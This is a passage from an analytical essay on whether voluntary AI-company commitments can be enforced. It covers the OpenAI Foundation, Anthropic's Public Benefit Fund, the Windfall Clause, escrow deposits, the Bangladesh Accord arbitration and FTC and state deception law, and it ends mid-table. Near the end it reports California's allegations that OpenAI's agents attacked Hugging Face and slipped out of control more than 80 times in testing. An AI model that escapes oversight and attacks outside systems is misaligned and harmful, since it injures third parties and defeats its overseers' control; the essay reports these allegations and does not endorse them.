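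Buffett's own gifts to the Gates Foundation were much firmer. In 2006 he set aside a block of shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, for the foundation and promised to give it 5% of the remaining shares each year. After twenty gifts, the last in 2025, he had transferred about 64% of the block (1 − 0.95²⁰) and could not take those shares back. He also set conditions, including that Bill or Melinda Gates stay active in the foundation and that it spend the value of each gift on top of a normal year's grants. Because he gave the shares annually, he could withhold the next gift if the foundation did not comply.

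Paying in instalments also left Buffett free to change his plans for the remaining shares, and a foundation that had budgeted for them could do little about it. In his 2006 letter he wrote that a new will would continue the commitment after his death. But in June 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the Gates Foundation would get nothing after he died, and that his children would direct his remaining fortune through a new trust.

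In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised 99% of their Facebook stock to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a limited liability company (LLC) that they control. The shares were worth about $45 billion at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times. Zuckerberg kept his voting rights, and the couple remained free to make investments, fund political causes and change their priorities. In 2025 the initiative stopped funding social advocacy and made biomedical research its main work. A free school in California that Chan had co-founded announced that it would close after losing the initiative's support. These changes did not break the 2015 pledge, because it had not promised money to any particular cause.

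### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation is the charity that controls OpenAI and appoints its board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the new for-profit company. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the stake at about $130 billion, its value at the restructuring. It is probably worth more now.

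In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that its foundation would initially commit $25 billion to two areas, health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI. OpenAI set no yearly amounts, end date or split between the two areas. This is at most partly a safety pledge, because the foundation could meet it while spending almost all of the money on health research.

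The stake already belongs to a charity, and OpenAI's managers can't simply take it back, partly because state officials oversee charitable assets. The $25 billion commitment is only the foundation's statement about how it will use roughly a fifth of that stake.

By the end of 2025 the foundation had awarded $40.5 million to 208 community non-profits. These grants came from a separate fund and equalled less than 0.2% of the $25 billion commitment. In 2026 the foundation promised a further $1 billion as it expanded its grant-making staff, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to spend $25 billion. An ordinary private foundation must pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be $6.5 billion on an endowment of $130 billion.

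A slow start may be reasonable, because the foundation's wealth is almost entirely in shares that aren't yet publicly traded, and giving away billions well requires staff it had not hired in 2025. But without committed yearly amounts, nobody can tell a slow start from a broken promise. OpenAI's promise of compute for its Superalignment team had the same problem.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

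Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October 2026, a month before it sold shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares, "subject to stockholder approval", to a wholly owned LLC. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic did not disclose at the time. The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI.

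The Public Benefit Fund is not mainly a safety pledge either. Anthropic explained that its safety research would stay inside the company because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund could grow to $100 billion without Anthropic spending any more on making its own models safe.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for the share sale records a contribution of 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) still said on 22 November that Anthropic "plans to dedicate" the shares, but the filing is better evidence.

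| Term | As announced in October 2026 | By late November 2026 | Does it bind Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of shares | Needed stockholders' approval | Contributed, according to the filing | Partly. The shares have moved, but to a company that Anthropic owns |
| A further 2% at each step | At the board's discretion | Baseline reportedly $83 a share | No |
| Payments to the public | No dates or amounts | No timetable | No |
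| No lobbying or political giving | Stated publicly | Repeated | Only as a public statement, unless the fund's own documents contain it |
| Who runs the fund | Details to follow | Details to follow | Nobody outside can tell yet |

Moving shares into a wholly owned LLC changes little by itself. A corporate group's accounts generally don't count shares that a subsidiary holds in its parent as outstanding, so the other stockholders give up very little until the LLC sells the shares or gives them away. Anthropic could also take the shares back if the LLC's documents allow it. In coal mining, a guarantee of this kind would be a self-bond.

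Nobody at the fund could easily resist such a reversal. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the fund holds Class N shares, which carry no votes until an outsider buys them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. It makes sense to keep the fund from voting, since managers could otherwise use it to protect their own jobs. But the fund then needs some other protection, such as an independent manager who must agree before any shares return to Anthropic.

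The LLC is also exempt from the 5% payout rule and much of the disclosure that applies to foundations. On $74 billion, the rule would require about $3.7 billion a year. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by Boston 25 News, thought the announcement showed what Anthropic intended to do later "rather than an act now". The contribution of shares since then makes that a little harsh, but it is still true of the payments. Anthropic loses some tax benefit by choosing an LLC because it can claim a deduction only when the shares reach a public charity, which gives it a modest reason to pass them on.

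The additional 2% steps are optional, and the share price that triggers each step after the first is unclear. If the baseline is $83, the first step comes at $124.50 a share. The second might come at $166, if each step adds half the baseline, or at $186.75, if each step is 50% above the last. At four times the baseline, the first reading gives six steps and a total of 17% of the company, while the second gives three steps and 11%. A promise that bound the board would have to specify how the steps are calculated.

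The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, a Reuters report, repeats Anthropic's statement that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes. That figure combines promises of very different strength. It includes the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their own shares. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the sale price, or about 7.5% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion, so they make up more than a third of the 20%. Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

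The employees' part is much firmer. When employees donate vested shares to charity, Anthropic matches them, giving three shares for each one from longer-serving staff and one for each one from newer staff. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* found in the filing that Anthropic had recorded a $2 billion expense for matching the shares donated in August 2026. Anthropic handed over about 28 million shares in October. Employees give first and can't undo their gifts, the ratio is fixed, and the company had to record the cost within the quarter. Even so, much of the stock goes to donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants but have no deadline for paying charities. Many employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

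Anthropic plans to publish a report on its progress towards public benefit. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* cites experts who think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. A list of the fund's payments, with recipients and dates, would be harder to embellish than a general account of the good done.

### The Windfall Clause

Anthropic's 2% steps resemble an older and stricter proposal. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) suggested that AI companies sign a contract to share extreme profits before anyone knows whether they will earn any. A company is more likely to agree while the payment is remote. The company would hold the money until it paid, but it would already have a duty to pay when the profits arrived.

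"The Windfall Clause" measures a company's profits as a share of world economic output. In its illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that earned $500 billion in a year would owe $4 billion, and one that earned $2 trillion would owe $209 billion. If the company thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $2 trillion in some future year, that chance adds only $209 million to its expected payment for the year.

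The main legal doubt is whether directors may give away so much of their stockholders' money. Delaware's courts allow corporate gifts of a reasonable size. In *Theodora Holding v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware court upheld a gift of stock worth about $528,000 to a charitable foundation, but that precedent may not cover a payment of $209 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that directors would sign when the expected cost was small and the company could hope to gain goodwill, better recruits and friendlier governments. That seems a fair argument at the time of signing, though stockholders would challenge it once the money was due. Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom than most companies to make such commitments, because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against wider interests.

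A company could also move its profits into an affiliate that never signed, so the contract would have to cover the whole group and any business that bought its technology. Rivals that did not sign might attract investors more easily, although a charge that starts at $100 billion of profit is unlikely to deter many investors. Some would prefer governments to tax the profits instead. A tax binds every company, but only in the country that passes it, and a legislature can repeal it.

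The hardest objection to answer is that a company that earns 2% of the world's output might have enough political influence to get the law changed. On paper, S is large and p is close to 1, because courts readily enforce a fixed debt and a listed company can't easily hide profits of $2 trillion. Handing over shares in advance partly avoids the political problem. OpenAI's restructuring gave the foundation a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, so OpenAI's board, unlike Anthropic's, will not have to decide at that point whether to be generous.

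The clause would do nothing for safety before the profits arrived, and perhaps nothing afterwards, since its purpose is to spread wealth.

### A deposit for the laboratory

A deposit can directly protect the invented laboratory's safety research pledge. Suppose the laboratory deposits $400 million, which it loses if anyone discovers that it has skipped a year. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is $200 million, equal to what it would save by skipping the year. Any loss of trust then makes skipping unprofitable.

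The laboratory's finance department would probably ask to get the money back gradually, in five yearly parts of $80 million. This sounds fair, because less of the pledge remains to be done each year. But skipping 2031 saves as much as skipping 2027:

| Year | Deposit still at stake | Expected loss from skipping, at p = 0.5 | Lost trust needed to deter skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $400 million | $200 million | Any amount |
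| 2028 | $320 million | $160 million | More than $80 million |
| 2029 | $240 million | $120 million | More than $160 million |
| 2030 | $160 million | $80 million | More than $240 million |
| 2031 | $80 million | $40 million | More than $320 million |

Coal regulators reduce this problem by holding back part of the bond until the plants on the restored land have survived. The deposit should similarly be held in full until the auditor has checked the last year of the commitment.

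Even the threat of losing the whole deposit can't secure a pledge for several years if the laboratory can lose it only once. Abandoning the pledge in 2029 would save the laboratory $600 million, while its expected loss would be only $350 million (87.5% of the deposit). The laboratory therefore has to refill the deposit after each payment. The duty to refill is itself a promise, but courts enforce a promise to pay a fixed sum more readily than a promise to do research.

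It should also deposit cash or government debt rather than its own shares. Anthropic's shares fell from $97.17 to $87.64 in the two trading days after their first. A $400 million deposit in those shares would have shrunk to about $361 million, too little to deter a breach at p = 0.5 unless the company would also lose some trust. Shares also lose most of their value when a company is in trouble, which is when it is most tempted to cut its safety research.

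The laboratory could add this clause to its agreement with the university centre, in place of the loan triggers if it has little debt:

> Before 1 January 2027, the Laboratory will place $400 million in US Treasury bills with an escrow bank that does no other business with it or with the Centre. If the auditor certifies that part of a year's safety research was still missing on 31 March, the bank will pay the Centre the value of the missing part, in place of the compute owed, and will pay the same sum to the charity named in Schedule B. The Laboratory will restore the deposit to $400 million within 60 days. If it does not, the Centre may sue for the shortfall and must pay what it recovers into the deposit. The Laboratory will receive the interest each year. The bank will return the deposit once the auditor has certified the research for 2031, and no part of it before then.

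Skipping a whole year now costs $400 million if the auditor finds out, and a smaller shortfall costs twice its value. At the assumed 0.8 chance of detection, the expected loss from skipping a year is $320 million, well above the $200 million saved. The second payment goes to a charity so that the centre gains nothing extra from a breach.

That second payment is also the most open to legal challenge. The rule against penalties also covers bonds, so a court might refuse to enforce anything beyond the loss the breach caused. The laboratory could word the payment as a conditional gift to the charity, which courts might be more likely to uphold in states that enforce charitable pledges. If a court still struck it out, the loss of trust would have to provide the last $50 million of deterrence, as it did when the laboratory owed only the missing compute.

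## Giving someone else the right to enforce

Under the deposit clause, the university centre may sue if the laboratory doesn't refill the account. But the centre might decide that a lawsuit would cost too much or damage its relations with a company whose models it wants to study. The penalty, S, deters the laboratory only if somebody is likely to collect it.

This problem is worst when the promise is made to the whole public. In the earlier example, a skipped year of research cost each American about 29 cents in expected harm. If a claim costs $3 million to bring, nobody will spend that to recover 29 cents, even if the law allows it, and everyone would rather somebody else brought the claim. Naming one counterparty gives the whole claim to a single organisation, which may then find it worth pursuing.

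Besides the legal right, that organisation needs information about the breach, money for lawyers and a reason to act. Suppose the centre has a 70% chance of winning and can't recover its $3 million in costs. It gains from a claim only if the shortfall is worth more than about $4.3 million (3 ÷ 0.7). Suppose the laboratory also gives the centre $2 million a year for unrelated work, and would withhold that money for five years after a claim. The minimum rises to about $18.6 million (13 ÷ 0.7). The laboratory could then underspend by $18 million a year, 9% of its commitment, and the centre would have no financial reason to object.

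### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Many of the clothing brands that bought from Bangladesh already had voluntary codes of conduct, and auditors had visited at least two of the factories in the building. Three weeks later, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed a five-year safety agreement with clothing brands. According to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories included 40 brands and retailers and eight Bangladeshi unions, and 220 brands had signed by July 2015.

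The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) worked in four steps:

1. Each brand listed its supplier factories. Those making about 65% of its Bangladeshi goods had to accept full inspections and repairs, and the others at least a first inspection for serious dangers.
2. A chief inspector, independent of the brands, unions and factories, ran the inspections. The inspector had two weeks to write each report and at most six to publish it, and the committee running the Accord could not interfere.
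3. The brands had to make each factory carry out the repairs by fixed dates, and to agree prices, loans or other help that made the repairs affordable. If a factory refused, they had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
4. The brands paid for the inspectors and for safety training in proportion to their production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.

For the first two years, the brands also had to keep ordering at least as much as before from their main factories, as long as the business remained viable. Otherwise a brand could have avoided the cost of repairs by moving its orders to another country.

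A union that thought a brand had broken the agreement first took its complaint to a steering committee of three company representatives, three union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to arbitration, in which private judges chosen for the case give a binding decision. Under a treaty called the New York Convention, courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration decisions made abroad and can refuse only on narrow grounds. If the unions won money from a German retailer in arbitration, they could therefore collect it through the German courts.

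The unions brought two cases in 2016, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). They alleged that two brands had neither made their factories fix hazards on time nor ensured that the factories could afford the repairs. The brands objected that the steering committee had never properly decided the disputes, but in September 2017 the arbitrators let the cases go ahead. One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018. IndustriALL announced that the second brand had agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for supply-chain workers. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that both brands had met all the terms by July.

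The Bangladesh Accord arbitrations are the best evidence that a voluntary safety pledge can be enforced, but enforcement was difficult. The unions could afford the cases because the law firm Covington & Burling represented them for free. The arbitrators kept the brands' names secret, as Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* explains. Customers therefore could not respond to the breach, and the brands lost little trust. The cases closed two months after the five-year Accord ended.

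By the end of the five years, the Accord had inspected more than 1,600 factories. By its own count, the factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Most had missed their original deadlines.

It is harder to tell how much the right to arbitrate contributed to this. Gap and Walmart refused to sign the Accord, and Gap objected specifically to the legal liability. They joined a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose members made their agreement with one another, not with unions. The Alliance covered fewer factories and reported 93% of repairs complete when it closed at the end of 2018. Like the Accord's figure, this is self-reported, and the Alliance had seven more months than the Accord. Many of its factories also supplied Accord brands, so pressure from the unions may have helped the Alliance. Still, the comparison suggests that inspections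 and the threat of lost orders accounted for much of the repair work in both programmes.

The Accord's other weakness was that neither the factory owners nor the Bangladeshi government had signed it. About 190 brands joined a successor agreement in 2018. But a factory that had lost its place in the programme sued, and Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord to close its office in the country. After a settlement, a new local body took over the inspections in June 2020. Factory owners, brands and unions each hold a third of the seats on its board.

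The brands and global unions kept their own contract, including the right to arbitrate. They signed the International Accord in 2021, extended it to Pakistan from 2023, and renewed it in November 2023 for three years, with an automatic renewal for three more. The pledge has now lasted more than eight years beyond its original term, though the unions now share control of inspections in Bangladesh with the owners of the inspected factories.

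### When the company chooses its own enforcers

In a community benefits agreement, a property developer promises local groups jobs, housing or training, usually in return for their support. Banks sign similar agreements when they want regulators to approve a merger. The groups are named parties and have given something in exchange, so they can usually sue.

Groups with the right to enforce an agreement may not use it, as happened with Atlantic Yards, a development in Brooklyn with a basketball arena and 6,430 planned apartments. In 2005 the developer, Forest City Ratner, signed an agreement with eight local groups that covered jobs and 2,250 affordable apartments. Some of the groups were new and depended on the developer's money. The agreement required an independent monitor to check compliance, but Forest City never hired one, and the groups did not force it to. In 2008 Forest City gave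 one of the groups, the housing organisation ACORN, $1.5 million in loans and grants when ACORN was in financial trouble, which gave ACORN an obvious reason not to sue.

Other local groups, which had not signed the 2005 agreement, threatened a fair-housing lawsuit and got better terms in 2014. The developer had to finish the affordable apartments by 31 May 2025 or pay $2,000 a month for each unfinished one. On that date 876 were unfinished, so the developer should have owed $1.75 million a month. But a state agency had the right to collect the money, and it did not do so because it feared a legal fight would delay the housing further. The developer, by then a different company, had also defaulted on its loans.

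The 2014 terms had a date, a number and a fixed penalty, but they failed because the enforcer wanted the project finished more than it wanted the money. Anyone enforcing an AI company's pledge may face the same choice.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 needed at least the tacit approval of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. Both agreed not to object, in exchange for OpenAI's promise to meet certain conditions. The White House, by contrast, gave up nothing to obtain voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023.

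A pledge made to everyone is hard to enforce because its beneficiaries could never organise a claim themselves. One solution is for an attorney general to sue on their behalf. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

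The directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a public report at least once a year and quarterly meetings with senior managers. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before its nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, and pay for the experts the state hires to review such a change. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree, so OpenAI can't amend it alone the way Anthropic amended its promise to pause.

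The memorandum sets no penalty, however, and the right to notice does not include a veto. The nonprofit's board may also give up the special shares through which it controls the company. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor could quietly stop checking.

The safety committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. The law professor Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all end up resolving such tensions in favour of financial interest. The committee's requests are only weak evidence against this, because nobody has published how long the delays lasted or what they cost.

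Not For Private Gain also checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026. It confirmed compliance with five and presumed it for eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. The other seven were doubtful, partly met or not yet due. OpenAI met one of those seven on 9 September by appointing the safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit company's. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the for-profit's board, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. The coalition found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help it oversee the company.

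California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July, but it relied on other laws. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. California probably chose these laws partly because the unfair-competition law allows civil penalties, while the memorandum names none.

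The complaint also suggests that a legal right to information may not be enough. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No judge has ruled on this yet, but if a state with subpoena powers has trouble finding out what happened, a university centre would probably have more trouble.

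### Anthropic's stockholders and trustees

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations requires Anthropic's directors to weigh profit against the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter as written, because it excludes profit from consideration.

Only stockholders with a minimum stake can sue over this balance. In a private company, they need 2% of the shares, which would be worth $30 billion at Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so going public has made a suit possible for far more investors. They would still find it very hard to win, because directors have met their duty if they were informed and had no personal interest in the decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A stockholder who invested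 to make money also has little reason to complain that Anthropic did too little safety research.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more practical power. It is meant to have five independent trustees, and its one special share lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trustees have no financial stake in the outcome. They can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they could replace the directors with people who would.

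The trustees can remove a director without proving a breach. This lets them respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but it also means that nothing Anthropic does obliges them to act. They appointed Jay Kreps to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. They have not publicly removed anyone, including after the board approved ending Anthropic's promise to pause, though they may have agreed with that decision.

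Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks to him more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right, the trust could resist outside investors who wanted less safety work, but not the people who run the company.

| | OpenAI's undertakings | Anthropic's public benefit status | Anthropic's trust |
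|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Two attorneys general | Stockholders with enough shares | The trustees |
| On what breach | A departure from the agreed terms | A decision that fails to balance the required interests | None needed |
| Remedy | A court order, with no set penalty | A court order, or damages | New directors |
| Who cannot act | Users, staff and the public | Users, the public and staff without enough shares | Users, staff and the public |
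| Record by December 2026 | No known suit based on the terms | No known suit | Directors appointed, with no known removals |

None of the three would help much with the laboratory's pledge. An attorney general might enforce a specific promise to spend $200 million, but OpenAI's undertakings don't contain one. Anthropic's stockholders and trustees could treat a missed spending target as one consideration among many.

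### Enforcers who settle, depend on the company or lack expertise

Settling can be reasonable. The unions got $2 million for repairs without waiting for a ruling they might have lost. But if the laboratory expects the centre to settle for half of what it is owed, S falls from $200 million to $100 million. With an 80% chance of detection, lost trust would then have to be worth $150 million instead of $50 million to deter a skipped year. A minimum settlement would limit this problem, and publishing the terms would at least let the laboratory's reputation suffer.

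Dependence is harder to prevent, because companies can help an enforcer in many ways besides paying it. A ban on other payments would have stopped Forest City's rescue of ACORN, but it would not stop a company from offering early access to a model or a job for the centre's director. A second enforcer with different funding gives some protection. If each had an independent 60% chance of acting on a breach, at least one would act 84% of the time. In practice the figure could be lower, because the two might share friends in the industry or each might wait for the other to act.

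Expertise is the easiest of the three to supply. The chief inspector determined which repairs were necessary, so the garment unions needed no engineers and only had to show that a brand had missed the deadlines. The laboratory's auditor can fill the inspector's role for computing jobs.

Arbitration also helps here because the parties can ask for an arbitrator who understands data centres. Arbitrators can supervise complicated work that a court would rather avoid, and a judge who enforces their decision doesn't normally re-examine the merits. But a wrong decision is almost impossible to appeal. Private rulings also give little guidance to anyone else, which is a good reason to publish them.

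### A counterparty and arbitration clause for the laboratory

The agreement could give the centre a partner and pay for both of them to act:

> The Centre and the non-profit named in Schedule C (the Enforcers) may each enforce this agreement. Neither may accept any other money, compute or model access from the Laboratory before 2034. Before 1 January 2027 the Laboratory will place $6 million with the escrow bank to pay the Enforcers' lawyers and experts, and it will restore that sum each January. Either Enforcer may begin arbitration 30 days after giving written notice of a breach, whether or not the parties have met. Three arbitrators, at least one with experience of running large computing systems, will rule within 180 days. They will accept the auditor's figures unless a party proves them wrong, and may order the Laboratory to pay what it owes, provide compute or open its records. If they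 find a claim frivolous, the Enforcer that brought it will repay its costs. All awards and settlements will be public, except for information that the Laboratory may remove from the auditor's report. Neither Enforcer may settle for less than 80% of the amount owed, or give up a later year's claim in a settlement, without the other's consent.

With its costs covered and no grants to lose, the centre could gain from claiming any shortfall, even one below $18.6 million. The non-profit receives nothing from an award, so it can object if the centre is too eager for compute or too quick to settle. The non-profit should already work on AI safety, since caring about the research is its only reason to act.

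The notice rule avoids the argument that delayed the Bangladesh cases, because no committee has to decide anything first. If the laboratory breached its 2027 commitment on 31 March 2028 and an enforcer gave notice that day, the arbitrators would have to rule by late October. The lawyers should add that a late ruling is still valid, or the losing side might use the missed deadline to challenge it.

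The laboratory would probably resist the $6 million fund, since it would be paying people to bring claims against it. But if it keeps its pledge and nobody brings a claim, it gets the money back and loses only what it could have earned on that money. At the 11-point gap used for the deposit, the loss is $660,000 a year, about a third of one percent of the yearly pledge.

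## When the law attaches to a voluntary statement

Even if the laboratory had signed nothing and had only announced its 10% commitment on a website, the laws against misleading people would still apply to it, because they cover a company's claims about its safety work as well as its prices.

Deception law can apply to public pledges that contract law doesn't cover. A plaintiff suing for breach of contract has to show that the company owed her the research, while a regulator bringing a deception case has to show that the company misled people about what it was doing. The regulator doesn't need a bargain or a named promisee, and often doesn't need to prove a loss.

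The drawback is that a broken promise about 2029 counts as deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it, had no reasonable basis for thinking it could, or went on advertising it after giving it up. If the laboratory's website still claims in 2029 that 10% of its research compute goes to safety when the true figure is 5%, that is a false statement about the present. If the laboratory had instead announced in January that it was cutting the share to 5%, it would have misled nobody about 2029. Deception law therefore does little about a company that abandons its pledge openly, and is much more useful against one that gradually cuts back without saying so.

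### Deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces the broadest of these laws. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy, the agency considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Customers can't sue under Section 5 themselves.

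The FTC has used this power against broken privacy promises for more than 25 years. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had promised not to rent out customers' personal data without their consent. It did so anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow the rentals. In 2004 the FTC alleged that the rentals were deceptive and that applying the new policy to data collected under the old one was unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned. An AI company that rewrites a safety pledge is in a somewhat better position, because its customers gave it nothing comparable in reliance on the old pledge, except perhaps a subscription fee.

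A company's first deception usually leads only to an FTC order, and the large penalties come if the company violates that order. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine, but it accepted an order that banned further misrepresentations and required outside privacy assessments for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had broken the order. This process may be too slow to enforce a five-year pledge.

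Materiality is also harder to show for a safety pledge than for a privacy promise. Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets may not care how much compute goes to safety research, and if she doesn't, a false figure is not material to her. The FTC would have a better case if a hospital or bank had asked about safety before signing a contract.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official told reporters the inquiry concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts.

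In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relies on an unnamed source quoted by Axios, the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, some marketing materials, and material about privacy policies. It reportedly also plans to question senior executives and to send demands to other AI companies later. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC will compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

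Nobody outside the FTC knows whether its inquiry will cover voluntary safety pledges. The agency has not disclosed whether it has found any violations or what action might follow, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, so he is involved in the administration's dealings with the companies he is investigating. Such inquiries can take years.

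### What the states have alleged

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. In August 2026, a group of them wrote to Sam Altman saying that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026).

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) mostly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, but it also cites OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for the Superalignment team. It alleges that the team got only 1% to 2%, much of it on the company's oldest and worst chips. The complaint takes these details from a New Yorker article and dates the promise to 2022 instead of July 2023. Its list of deceptive statements doesn't include the compute promise, and the nearest entry is a claim that OpenAI misrepresented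 its safety testing. Florida therefore seems to be using the broken promise mainly to suggest that OpenAI's other assurances were insincere.

Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If the invented laboratory had misled its customers in the same way, 20,000 violations at the maximum penalty would cost it as much as it saved by skipping a year. A court might count one violation for each misled customer, or only one for each false statement. OpenAI has millions of users in Florida, so the total penalty could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the maximum for each one.

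California's suit over the Hugging Face attack rests on more specific statements. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge accepts both allegations, California will not need to show what OpenAI intended to do years later, because the assurance described how it was testing its models at the time.

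OpenAI answers that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That argument might help OpenAI show that it took reasonable care, but it is a weaker defense against the charge of misleading the public, since other companies' accidents don't make OpenAI's own assurances true. No court has ruled on either claim.

California wants court-ordered safeguards, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of the incident. A settlement before trial would probably keep much of that evidence private.

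### Statements to investors

Under Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), people who buy or sell shares can recover damages if a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement and they lost money because they relied on it. The SEC can bring its own case for penalties without proving that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague aspirations. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's code of conduct. Investors sued, arguing that the company had misled them by promoting the code. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected their claim because such a code is "inherently aspirational" and doesn't promise that everybody will follow it.

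Specific statements about safety are legally riskier than vague ones. Massey Energy told investors that its accident rate was falling before an explosion in one of its coal mines killed 29 people in 2010. A judge let the investors' claim go ahead, and it settled for $265 million. The Brazilian mining company Vale gave assurances about its dams in sustainability reports before one collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. In 2023, Vale paid $55.9 million to settle the SEC's claim that it had misled investors. Vale's case is closer to an AI pledge because many of the statements at issue were in documents that no law required it to publish.

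A court would probably treat the laboratory's possible statements like this:

| What the laboratory tells investors | Probable result |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Too vague to be false |
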